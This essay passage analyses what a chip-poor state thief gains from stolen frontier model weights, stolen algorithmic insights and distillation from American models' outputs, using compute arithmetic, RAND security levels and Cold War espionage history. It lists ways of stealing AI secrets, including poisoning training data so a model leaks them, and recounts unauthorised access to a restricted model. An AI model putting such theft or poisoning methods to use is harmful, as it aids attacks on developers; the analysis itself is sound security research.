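The thief could also use the stolen model to train a domestic one. Even in the unfavourable case, 10,000 chips would produce 8.6 billion tokens of training data a day, or about 260 billion a month. Anyone who has the weights can also record the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which carries more information than the text alone, and no company can limit how many questions they put to the model. The thief could then serve the public with a smaller model trained on this data and never put the stolen one on the market. Training the smaller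 model would also take compute, but running it could take much less than running the stolen one.

A thief with few chips could not run a stolen model for a whole economy. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI could deploy the equivalent of about 7 million human workers, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million, using some 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference. Even 7 million is well under 1% of the world's workforce. With 10,000 chips, the thief would have about a fiftieth of OpenAI's capacity, enough to equip a ministry or a few large companies.

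Large-scale automated AI research also requires running many copies of a model, but the copies may need less compute than their experiments. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the frontier laboratories at around 10,000, so a few thousand capable agents would already be a large addition. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, a leading company runs about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. The copies use 6 per cent of the company's compute and their experiments use 35 per cent. These are guesses about systems that do not exist yet, but if the proportions are even roughly right, a thief would run out of compute for experiments long before it ran out of automated researchers.

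### How fast the weights lose value

A stolen model stays the same while others improve. The thief loses its advantage once it could have trained an equally good model itself, or once someone else publishes one.

In the illustration, a developer with 100,000 chips could train the model in 145 days, so stealing it would save less than five months. A developer with 10,000 chips would need four years if it started now, but it would finish sooner if it waited for more efficient methods. If the computation needed for the same result falls fourfold a year, which is Ord's rate for the fall in cost, its best plan is to wait about 15 months and then train for about nine. Theft would therefore save it about two years. Ord's rate includes better hardware, so a developer stuck with old chips would save even more time. These estimates support the view that a shortage of chips makes weights more valuable.

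Open-weight models may soon match a stolen one. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored 152 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, close to what GPT-5 had scored the previous August. Someone who had stolen GPT-5 on the day of its release would have had at most about nine months before anyone could download a model with a similar score. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which scored 8 points higher. Benchmarks may exaggerate how fast open-weight models catch up, because small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to do better on tests than in use. A stolen model might therefore remain more reliable for some time than an open-weight model with the same score.

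Stealing one released model would advance a Chinese laboratory by months if its own models already come close to the American ones on benchmarks. An unreleased model could be worth more, because it may be more advanced and nobody outside the company can yet buy access to it. In either case, the thief would have to steal newer models repeatedly to keep the advantage.

### The theft in AI 2027

The best-known account of such a theft is a forecast, AI 2027, in which China steals the weights of Agent-2, the most advanced model of a fictional American company called OpenBrain, in early 2027. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) explains the reasoning. In the scenario, China's leading developer is about six months behind until the theft, which narrows the gap considerably. The lead matters more than it used to because American models have become good enough to speed up AI research, so an advantage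 can grow by itself. The US government learns of the theft within about a month and helps OpenBrain tighten its security.

Dean calls many of his predictions highly uncertain. He drew partly on anonymous polls at AI security workshops, where participants largely agreed that some state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops know the subject well but may be unusually worried about it. Dean expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national effort around mid-2026. There was no public sign of this by late 2026, when DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were still separate companies. If China had to split scarce chips among several competing developers, it would get less out of Agent-2 than the scenario implies.

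### How well the laboratories guard their weights

RAND defined five security levels based on which attackers a system can likely stop. The table uses the budgets Dean lists for each kind of attack.

| Level | Attackers it can likely stop | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Up to $1 million |
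| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

A thief could reach the weights through computer networks, people, suppliers or buildings, and RAND warns that strong protection against one route does not make up for weak protection against another. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who mostly agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

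The size of the files helps defenders. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so a company can limit how fast data leaves its network and watch for large transfers. Stricter measures can disrupt work. Some of RAND's experts wanted to restrict access to the weights to a few dozen people, while Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at the leading companies used them in their daily work.

In April 2025 Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 and thought Google might be at level 3. He expected the leading American companies to reach level 3 during 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes their security in 2026 as "broadly equivalent" to that level. This fits Dean's forecast, although he used a stricter definition, a 95 per cent chance of resisting an attempt to take the weights within two months. According to the commentary, Anthropic also has some measures closer to level 4, including limits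 on outgoing data. Anthropic enforces those limits in its network, whereas RAND's level 4 calls for enforcing them in hardware.

The commentary also recounts how, in April 2026, an unauthorised group used access meant for a contractor to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model. The group could use the model, which is much less than having its weights, but the lapse suggests that a company's defences can be weaker in practice than on paper.

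Whether level 3 is good enough depends on who the thief is. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* defends it as appropriate for current models because it guards against criminals who might steal weights and publish them. The paper also says that real assurance would take level 5, but that no company should attempt this alone while less careful rivals rush ahead. Anthropic says that it is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", which may well be true, but the Chinese state is more capable than most attackers. A company at level 3 could not count on its defences against an intelligence agency, and the absence of any reported theft would be weak evidence that they had held.

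## What stolen research methods and designs are worth with few chips

Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, while knowledge of how the maker built it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The thief still has to supply the compute for that training. The value of this knowledge to a developer with few chips depends on how fast methods improve, how far behind the developer was, and how much compute the methods need before they improve results.

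### What counts as an insight

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study, count both an idea and the code that puts it into practice as algorithmic insights. They leave out weights, raw datasets and knowledge that is already public. Since the leading companies now publish little, the clearest examples are older ones:

- Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. Earlier networks called LSTMs read a text one token after another, so much of the calculation had to wait its turn. A transformer compares the tokens in a passage with one another all at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.
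- The "Chinchilla" result, which DeepMind published in 2022, concerns how to divide a fixed amount of training compute. By the rule of thumb 6 × N × D, doubling the number of weights (N) leaves enough compute for only half as much text (D). Developers had been following an earlier result that favoured larger models. DeepMind found that they should increase weights and text in equal proportion.
- Speculative decoding makes a finished model faster. A small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one checks them together, instead of producing each in turn. A thief with stolen weights and no serving software would badly want methods like this.

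An insight can stay valuable for longer than a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training models on human ratings of their answers. Someone who had learned this technique before its inventors published it could have used it to improve every model they trained from then on, though it would not have given them a model to run.

### The arithmetic of a gap in methods

Researchers combine methods and chips in one formula:

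effective compute = efficiency of methods × physical compute

Suppose that Chinese developers have a tenth of the chips, that their methods are a year behind, and that methods become three times as efficient in their use of compute each year. The total gap in effective compute is then 10 × 3, or thirtyfold. Stealing every American method would reduce it to the tenfold gap in chips, which theft of methods can't close. The total gap is the gap in chips multiplied by the yearly gain in efficiency, compounded over the number of years behind.

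Stolen methods multiply what a thief can do with its chips, so the number of extra chips they are worth is proportional to the number it already has. A threefold gain is worth 20,000 extra chips to a developer with 10,000, and 200,000 to a developer with 100,000.

Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers it from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and looks at the most efficient models of each period. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* gives a best guess based on a literature review, though its author admits the number might change from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model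 has needed to reach a given score.

The table applies each estimate to a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips and methods a year behind. To convert the gaps into months, it assumes that the leader's training compute also grows fivefold a year, the *International AI Safety Report*'s figure for the largest models.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Total gap before theft | Months behind before theft | Months behind after stealing every method |
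|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 30× | 15 | 10 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2× to 6× | 20× to 60× | 16 to 14 | 12 to 8 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9× (range 3× to 40×) | 90× | 14 | 7 |
| Epoch AI | 10× (range 2× to 50×) | 100× | 14 | 7 |
| MIRI | 60× | 600× | 13 | 5 |

The central estimates imply that a complete theft brings the thief five to nine months closer to the leader. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. That rate would put the benefit near the lower end of the range. The disagreement over the rate is unlikely to end soon. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude and calls for better data on frontier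 models.

These figures are a best case for the thief, because a developer has to train a new model to use a stolen training method. If training takes three months and methods elsewhere keep improving threefold a year, the leader's methods will be about 1.3 times better by the time the new model is ready, which widens the gap from tenfold to thirteenfold.

Some of the measured progress may come from better training data, which a thief doesn't get by learning a technique. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, it should have increased about a millionfold between the two models, yet their designs are not very different. Epoch AI thinks better data explains a large part of the increase, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and on practice tasks for their models. If half of the threefold lead in the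 example came from data (a factor of about 1.7, since the gains multiply), stealing every technique would still leave a seventeenfold gap.

### Secrets against clusters

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that within a few years, breakthroughs in methods would "matter more than a 10x or 100x larger cluster", and that leaking them was a much bigger issue than the export controls on chips.

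One of his reasons was that methods were improving about threefold a year, on top of gains from making better use of what models could already do. The leading laboratories had stopped publishing, so he expected American companies to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. He also thought that developers would soon run out of text to train on. After that, he expected, a country could not build better models by adding chips unless it had new methods, such as letting models learn from their own attempts at problems.

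If methods improve threefold a year, a tenfold advantage takes about two years to build up and a hundredfold advantage about four. At Epoch AI's figure of tenfold a year, these take one year and two years. Aschenbrenner's numbers therefore depend on long leads, and at least one important lead was short. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was close to the kind of breakthrough he described, and several laboratories followed within months. A four-month lead gives an advantage of 1.4 times at the threefold rate and 2.2 times at the tenfold rate.

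Aschenbrenner could answer that the leads are short because the laboratories leak. He predicted that they would leak key breakthroughs within one to two years. Outsiders can rarely tell a leak from an independent rediscovery, but rivals can reproduce much of a breakthrough without a leak. Epoch AI describes how a small academic team that knew only the outline of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 built RoseTTAFold, another program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of it. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90 for AlphaFold 2, and may have used about half the compute. Much of a breakthrough's value becomes public when its maker shows that it works, so a thief gains only the rest.

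In April 2026 Epoch AI concluded that developers with a tenth of their competitors' compute probably could not make up the difference by copying methods. It observed that methods spread in both directions. American companies can read DeepSeek's papers, for example, which describe a way to shrink the record of the conversation that a model keeps in memory and a way to train models by trial and error with less compute. This argument applies better to ordinary borrowing than to secret theft, which can run one way. But if Chinese companies publish their best methods and steal the American ones, both sides will have each other's best methods, and the tenfold gap in compute will remain.

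Epoch AI also argued that some methods help most at large scale, and experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* support this. The researchers removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes since LSTMs gave a gain of 7.9 times, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. A thief who collected many small tricks would therefore gain less than their individual results suggest.

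The switch from LSTMs to transformers was different because its benefit grew with compute. According to Epoch AI, transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. On that trend, a developer with a tenth of the compute gets a gain about 2.6 times smaller from the same idea. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the training runs of 2023 and attribute 88 per cent of the progress they can account for (on a logarithmic scale) to transformers and the Chinchilla result. Their largest models had 29 million weights, so this is a very long extrapolation, and the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

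Finally, Epoch AI argued that copying still takes experiments, because a developer has to find out which of its rival's methods work on its own data and chips. MiniMax and Zhipu spend heavily on experiments, which suggests that copying does not remove this cost. That is true, but the need for experiments is also a reason to steal. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* reports that the largest advances have historically needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good in small experiments and fail in large ones. A laboratory with few chips is the least able to discover these failures itself, so the most useful thing for it to steal could be a list of what a richer rival tried at full scale and abandoned.

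Data on released models also suggest that Aschenbrenner overestimated how much secrets matter at the frontier. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to separate the effect of training compute on benchmark scores from the effects of release date, developer and particular model. For the best models, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The compute used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements shared by the whole field multiplied effective compute by only 7.5.

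Methods mattered much more for smaller models. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. A Chinese company might therefore gain more from stolen methods for building compact models than from methods for building the largest ones. A country short of chips also needs compact models to serve users, because they take little compute to run. But the estimates for developers also include the benefit of good data and of learning from other models. Microsoft's high figure is probably due largely to its small Phi models, which it trained mostly on text that bigger models had written. The study also relies mainly on one benchmark and ends before most reasoning models appeared.

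This evidence makes a factor of 10 to 100 look too high for a Chinese laboratory already close to the frontier. Aschenbrenner's argument about running out of text is harder to dismiss. The formula assumes that a developer with worse methods can reach the same result by using more compute. If old methods reach a limit that more chips cannot overcome, the value of a method that gets past that limit can't be measured in chips, and a country without it would have to discover or steal it.

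### How insights leak

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their study in July 2026 as a companion to RAND's earlier work on model weights, and used the same five levels of attacker. Twenty experts judged which attacks each level could carry out and how well various defences would work. Ten did so at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. The researchers also interviewed eight experts and searched the literature for real cases.

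They arrived at 44 ways to obtain an insight, which they call attack vectors, in nine categories. These range from hacking and bribery to wiretaps, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Most also appear in the study of weights. Six are specific to insights:

- drawing information out of employees in conversation
- learning it from former employees
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening to an office from outside
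- watching or listening from inside
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later reveals secrets.

Five of the six methods work by observing people or getting them to talk. The experts consistently treated human intelligence as the most serious kind of threat, mainly because an insight is much smaller than a weight file. The size of weight files helps a company guard them, but an insight may exist in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of many employees, and a short conversation may be enough to pass it on. The Chinchilla result, for example, fits in a sentence. The experts thought that even an amateur with $1,000 could exploit some of the weaknesses, such as exposed passwords or the knowledge of former employees. Aschenbrenner had made the same complaint less formally, writing that a spy could attend parties in San Francisco or look through office windows.

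People can pass on an idea in conversation much more easily than a working system. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention training pipelines that take tens of thousands of lines of code. To get one, a thief needs files like those the former Google engineer Linwei Ding copied, or has to hire people who can rebuild it. Rebuilding a system from a description takes compute, and the laboratories with the fewest chips have the least of it.

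The main defence is to divide knowledge up so that no single employee can reveal all of it. At the second-highest level of security, a company would have to restrict international travel and allow remote work only from approved places. At the highest, it would have to keep its most sensitive research in isolated buildings, forbid remote work on it and stop anyone from working in more than one of the most secret areas. It might also have to house researchers on site. These measures would slow AI researchers down, because they often need to combine ideas from several areas. Aschenbrenner thought the delay worthwhile for the country, even if no company would choose it alone. If the precautions made American research a tenth slower, a year's progress would bring a 2.7-fold gain instead of a threefold one, but American companies would keep that gain to themselves if the precautions worked.

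Most of the panel were security specialists, and only one participant was listed as an expert in AI research. Their judgement about how secrets leak therefore deserves more weight than any impression they had of what the secrets are worth, which the study did not measure. The study does state that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to use it. A thief without these could still sell the recipe, or use part of it to fix a particular weakness.

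### Stolen designs in the Cold War

The Soviet bloc spent decades copying Western technology that it had trouble manufacturing. In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. A few years later the Soviet Union and its allies agreed to build a compatible family, called the Unified System or Ryad, and gave up some of their own designs to do so. Copying let them use a large body of existing software. But the first machines reached users only in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced its next family. Factories in the bloc also struggled to make circuits and disk drives as good as IBM's.

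East Germany made microelectronics a national priority in 1977. Its engineers copied Western chips, including the Z80 processor, and the Stasi, the security ministry, obtained documents, samples and embargoed equipment for them. In September 1988 the manufacturer Carl Zeiss Jena presented Erich Honecker, the country's leader, with its first one-megabit memory chip. Zeiss never mass-produced it, while Japanese companies were already selling one-megabit chips in large numbers. A year later the chief economic planner, Gerhard Schürer, told the leadership that East German microelectronics cost several times the international level and needed over 3 billion marks a year in subsidies.

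The historian Kristie Macrakis found in *Does Effective Espionage Lead to Success in Science and Technology?* (2004) that the Stasi was good at acquiring technology, but that this did not make East German science and industry successful. A country that copies stays behind the one it copies from, and the Stasi's secrecy hampered the scientists who were supposed to use what it obtained. The Soviet Union had similar trouble, and its acquisitions often led to technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017).

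Despite all this, the best statistical study indicates that the spying had some value. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used a Stasi database that recorded what informants sent from the West between 1970 and 1989. BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage* puts the total at 189,725 pieces of information, each with its date of receipt and the informant's code name. The two economists tested whether an East German industry caught up with its West German counterpart as more information about that industry arrived. One of their charts, which the American Economic Association reproduced, shows East German computer production alongside the inflow of reports.

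"Industrial Espionage and Productivity" estimates that, without the espionage, the ratio of East German to West German total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. A small number of high-quality reports accounted for most of the benefit, and industries closer to the West German technological frontier gained the most.

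The spying raised East German productivity but left most of the gap with West Germany in place. ITIF (2020), an American think tank, puts West German productivity at 3.6 times East Germany's at the end of the period. Without the spying, it would have been about 4.2 times. ITIF was summarising a 2017 version of the study, in which the overall effect was 10.3 per cent and electronics gained 41 per cent, so the exact size depends on the method. The Stasi may also have concentrated on industries in which the government was investing anyway. Some of the improvement would then have come from that investment, unless the statistical controls removed its effect.

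Macrakis's findings are compatible with those of the two economists, because she asked whether espionage made East Germany a technological success, while they asked whether the country would have done worse without it. The economists measured productivity, which corresponds to methods in the formula for effective compute. Output depends on productivity and on the amount of labour and capital, just as effective compute depends on methods and on the number of chips. Espionage raised East German productivity, but it could not supply the factories and machines the country lacked.

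Copying may have become harder since then, at least for weapons. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), in the journal International Security, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli compare two attempts at imitation. Before the First World War, Germany matched Britain's new battleships within a few years. China has had far more trouble matching the American F-22 fighter, especially its engines, despite extensive espionage. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A modern fighter has a huge number of parts that affect one another, so a small error in one can spoil the whole aircraft. Preventing such errors takes knowledge that teams gain through long experience, and much of it is not recorded in blueprints.

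### Where the analogy with software fails

Anyone can copy software exactly, at almost no cost. A factory with stolen chip designs has to learn to make each layer precisely enough, and an aircraft company may wait years for a test flight. An AI developer with stolen code can run it the same day and can often tell within days whether a change to its training method helps. AI engineers still learn much of their skill through experience, especially in keeping thousands of chips working together, but they can practise far more often than fighter engineers.

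Chinese AI developers are also much closer to the frontier than East German chipmakers were. Their researchers read the same papers as American researchers, have trained strong models and often use the same Nvidia chips. If Glitz and Meyersson's finding about industries near the frontier applies to AI, these developers should get more out of each stolen insight than East Germany usually did, though they also have less left to learn.

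The shortage is also different. East Germany could not make good one-megabit chips in quantity, even with the technology its spies stole. A Chinese developer with 10,000 Nvidia chips can use an American training recipe on a smaller scale and get part of the benefit. Its position is closer to East Germany's if a method works only in very large training runs, or if it has to adapt American methods to Huawei's chips, which would mean rewriting and retesting much of the stolen code.

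Insights in AI also lose their value sooner. Glitz and Meyersson measured the effect of two decades of Stasi spying in industries whose techniques could stay useful for years. If AI methods improve threefold a year, a developer that was a year behind, stole everything once and then made no progress of its own would be a year behind again twelve months later. To keep up by theft, it would need sources that lasted as long as the Stasi's informants and reported much faster.

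## What training on American models' answers can replace

Any customer can buy a model's answers, unlike its weights or the secret methods used to make it. These answers can replace much of the training data that a developer would otherwise have to write, buy or generate, and some of the research behind that data. But the student model still needs pre-training, and most of the trial and error that follows it.

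### From questions to a trained student

The developer starts by choosing questions. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) that choosing them is now often the hardest part. Datasets contain on the order of a million questions, and the best ones come with an environment where the student model can later train on the same kind of task.

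The developer then asks the teacher the questions and saves the responses. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes how one team did this for a web research agent. The team let proprietary models search the live internet and recorded their reasoning, searches, results and final answers. It then removed records with failed searches, broken formatting or wrong answers, and used a language model to filter out records of generally poor quality. About 33,000 records remained.

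The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to predict each token of the teacher's responses. The procedure is the same as in pre-training but uses far less text. "Distillation" originally meant training the student on the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A thief with stolen weights would have these, but Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that the companies' interfaces don't reveal what this method needs. An outside customer therefore has to train on the text alone.

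Finally, the student practises by itself. In reinforcement learning, it attempts each problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with distillation on the same mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning beat distillation for every model but one. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone, though the researchers could test this combination only on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

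The combination works well because reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, and imitating a teacher makes them more likely. Suppose a student model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts. If it makes 16 attempts, it has a 1.6 per cent chance of at least one success. If imitating a teacher raises its success rate to 5 per cent, that chance becomes 56 per cent. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation did more to increase the number of problems a student could solve given many attempts, while reinforcement learning did more to make it right the first time, which fits this explanation.

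According to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a teacher can also clean a developer's existing data and grade the student's work when no simple program can, such as a large program converted to another language. Lambert doubts that grading matters much so far. He says model graders are messy to work with and the strongest American models cost too much to use this way.

### The stages that remain

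| Stage | What a teacher's answers can replace | What the developer still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Some of the text, and part of the work of cleaning it | Nearly all the compute |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Most of the worked examples | A little compute, and experiments to find out which examples help |
| Reinforcement learning | The first successes on hard problems, and some grading | Practice tasks, software, and compute for the student's own attempts |
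| Serving users | Nothing directly, though a smaller student costs less to run | Chips for every answer |

Reinforcement learning is the most compute-intensive part of post-training, and most of that compute is used to generate attempts. Lambert stresses that the student model has to generate these attempts itself, because the training works by correcting what the student does.

Beren Millidge argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) that the real leaps in capability come from this stage. Millidge works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs. In his experience, developers rarely get stuck because a model can't get a first success. They have more trouble building varied practice tasks that a model can't cheat on, and checkers that don't make mistakes. He also points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 from a pre-trained model using only reinforcement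 learning, with no worked examples of reasoning. This was less efficient and the result was a little odd, but it worked. A developer that lost access to its teacher model could also have its own model try each problem many times and train on the correct attempts, though this would take more compute.

### What DeepSeek's small models show

The best-known measurement of distillation comes from DeepSeek, which trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's responses. It used about 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 4 billion tokens. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

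| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B student needs about a fifth as much arithmetic per token as R1 and scores within 5 points of it on MATH, but more than 20 points below it on the other two tests. The smallest student still does well on MATH but lacks most of R1's ability on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score 25 per cent.

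These students still relied on pre-training, which Alibaba had already done. Alibaba reported using up to 18 trillion tokens for the Qwen2.5 models, 4,500 times as many as in DeepSeek's examples. At 6 × N × D, pre-training the 32B model on that much text would take about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as the 4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates for R1.

Some of the most dramatic claims for distillation overlook the compute used to pre-train the student. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter student of a later version of DeepSeek's R1 matched Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the AIME mathematics test, although the larger model had taken nearly 60,000 times as much training compute. But the student was built on a smaller Qwen3 model, and Alibaba pre-trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so the larger model's pre-training can't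 have taken more than about 30 times as much compute as the smaller one's. The paper's comparison seems to count only the distillation stage for the student.

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves across many tasks. It found that models distilled from R1 needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models to reach the same GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times less for MATH. Because these results were so far apart, it looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56 per cent of the time. Epoch AI's conclusion, which it calls a weak guess, is that distillation can probably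 cut the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but not by the tenfold needed to close the gap with the richest American companies.

A developer that owns the teacher model can do better than one that collects a rival's answers. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports that distilling small models from a larger one in Apertus, a family of open models, took 2 to 10 times less compute than pre-training comparable models normally does. The training used 1.7 trillion tokens, far more than any company is known to have collected from a rival.

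### Tasks outside the training questions

A student model could score well by learning the kinds of question its developer asked the teacher model, but do poorly at anything else. Several 2026 studies tested this, mostly on small models.

*Interaction Scaling* (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter student 44 tasks unlike those in its training. The teacher solved 20 of them at the first attempt, and the student solved about 10. With two attempts at each task, the student solved 14, which suggests that it had partly acquired some skills but couldn't use them reliably. Reinforcement learning can reduce this kind of weakness.

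*ActionOPD* (2026) found smaller but consistent benefits from training student models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to copy a teacher model's decisions about what to do next, rather than its exact words. On four sets of agent tasks excluded from training, the students' average score rose by 3.3 to 6.9 percentage points.

In some experiments, imitation made models worse at other things. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared copies of the same models trained on the same data, either by imitation or by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The copies trained by reinforcement learning improved across many subjects, while those trained by imitation sometimes lost general abilities. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the effect of imitation depended on the model. Imitation training on mathematics helped Alibaba's Qwen3 with some knowledge and planning tasks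 but made Google's Gemma 3 worse at everything outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning also caused some losses.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for the disagreement. Performance in other subjects first fell and then recovered as training continued, so a study that stopped early would find only harm. Training on checked solutions with long reasoning consistently improved performance in other subjects, while training on poor solutions did damage. The student models also became less safe as their reasoning improved. Kratsios had complained that distillation lets developers strip out security protocols, but this result suggests that some protections can weaken without anyone trying to remove them.

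These results support Epoch AI's caution about benchmark scores. A distilled model gains abilities it can use on other tasks, but a test that resembles its training questions will exaggerate them. A large Chinese laboratory would start with a stronger model and add much more reinforcement learning, so its distilled models would probably retain more of these abilities than the small models in these studies.

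### The price of 100 billion tokens

Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, these tokens would cost $1.5 million. The real price would depend on the model, the share of tokens in questions rather than answers, and any discount from resellers, but even at five times the assumed price, the total would be $7.5 million.

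If the teacher uses 100 billion parameters for each token, generating the data takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹, or 2 × 10²² FLOP. That is 0.5 per cent of the estimate for training R1. A developer with 10,000 H100s and a model as good as the teacher could generate as many tokens in under six hours in the favourable case of the earlier illustration, or in about 12 days in the unfavourable case, with a trillion active parameters. Training a student of the same size on the data takes three times as many operations as generating it, and the student's developer has to supply that computing power itself.

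CNAS says distillation "spares Chinese developers' own limited compute for other uses" because American data centres generate the data. This is true, but these figures show that it spares little compute if one counts only the calculations that produce the answers. A customer pays $1.5 million mainly to benefit from what the developer spent on making the teacher model skilful, including failed experiments and practice tasks.

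The saving looks larger if one counts the compute a developer would need to produce equally good data without the teacher. Suppose that its own model, also with 100 billion active parameters, solves the problems once in a hundred attempts. It would have to generate 10 trillion tokens to keep 100 billion, which takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the estimate for R1. If it succeeded once in ten attempts, it would need 5 per cent of the R1 estimate. CNAS is therefore most persuasive about skills in which the teacher is far ahead, and the saving shrinks as the developer catches up.

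Narrow skills can be very cheap to copy. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic counts a test attack on its defences as successful if the attacker collects about 10,000 transcripts and their model really improves on agent tests in coding, hacking or biology. At 10,000 tokens each, these transcripts would cost $1,500.

Chinese developers could replace some of the American models' answers with work by paid experts. American companies spend billions of dollars on experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, which Millidge describes as distilling from humans. He thinks Chinese companies could hire equally good experts at home, but use American models because they are much cheaper and less trouble. CNAS, however, takes China's underdeveloped expert-data industry as a sign that its laboratories depend on distillation. Both could be right, since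 a company can depend on a cheap supplier for now and still be able to replace it, though doing so would take money and time.

CNAS also states that the tokens taken from Claude, even if split equally among three Chinese companies, would exceed the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1 "by orders of magnitude". But by its own figures, the companies took 150 to 400 billion tokens in total and R1 used 6.4 billion, so an equal share would be about 8 to 21 times as large. DeepSeek also accounted for only about 1 per cent of the exchanges, rather than a third. More data doesn't bring a proportional improvement once the student model has learned what it can from the examples.

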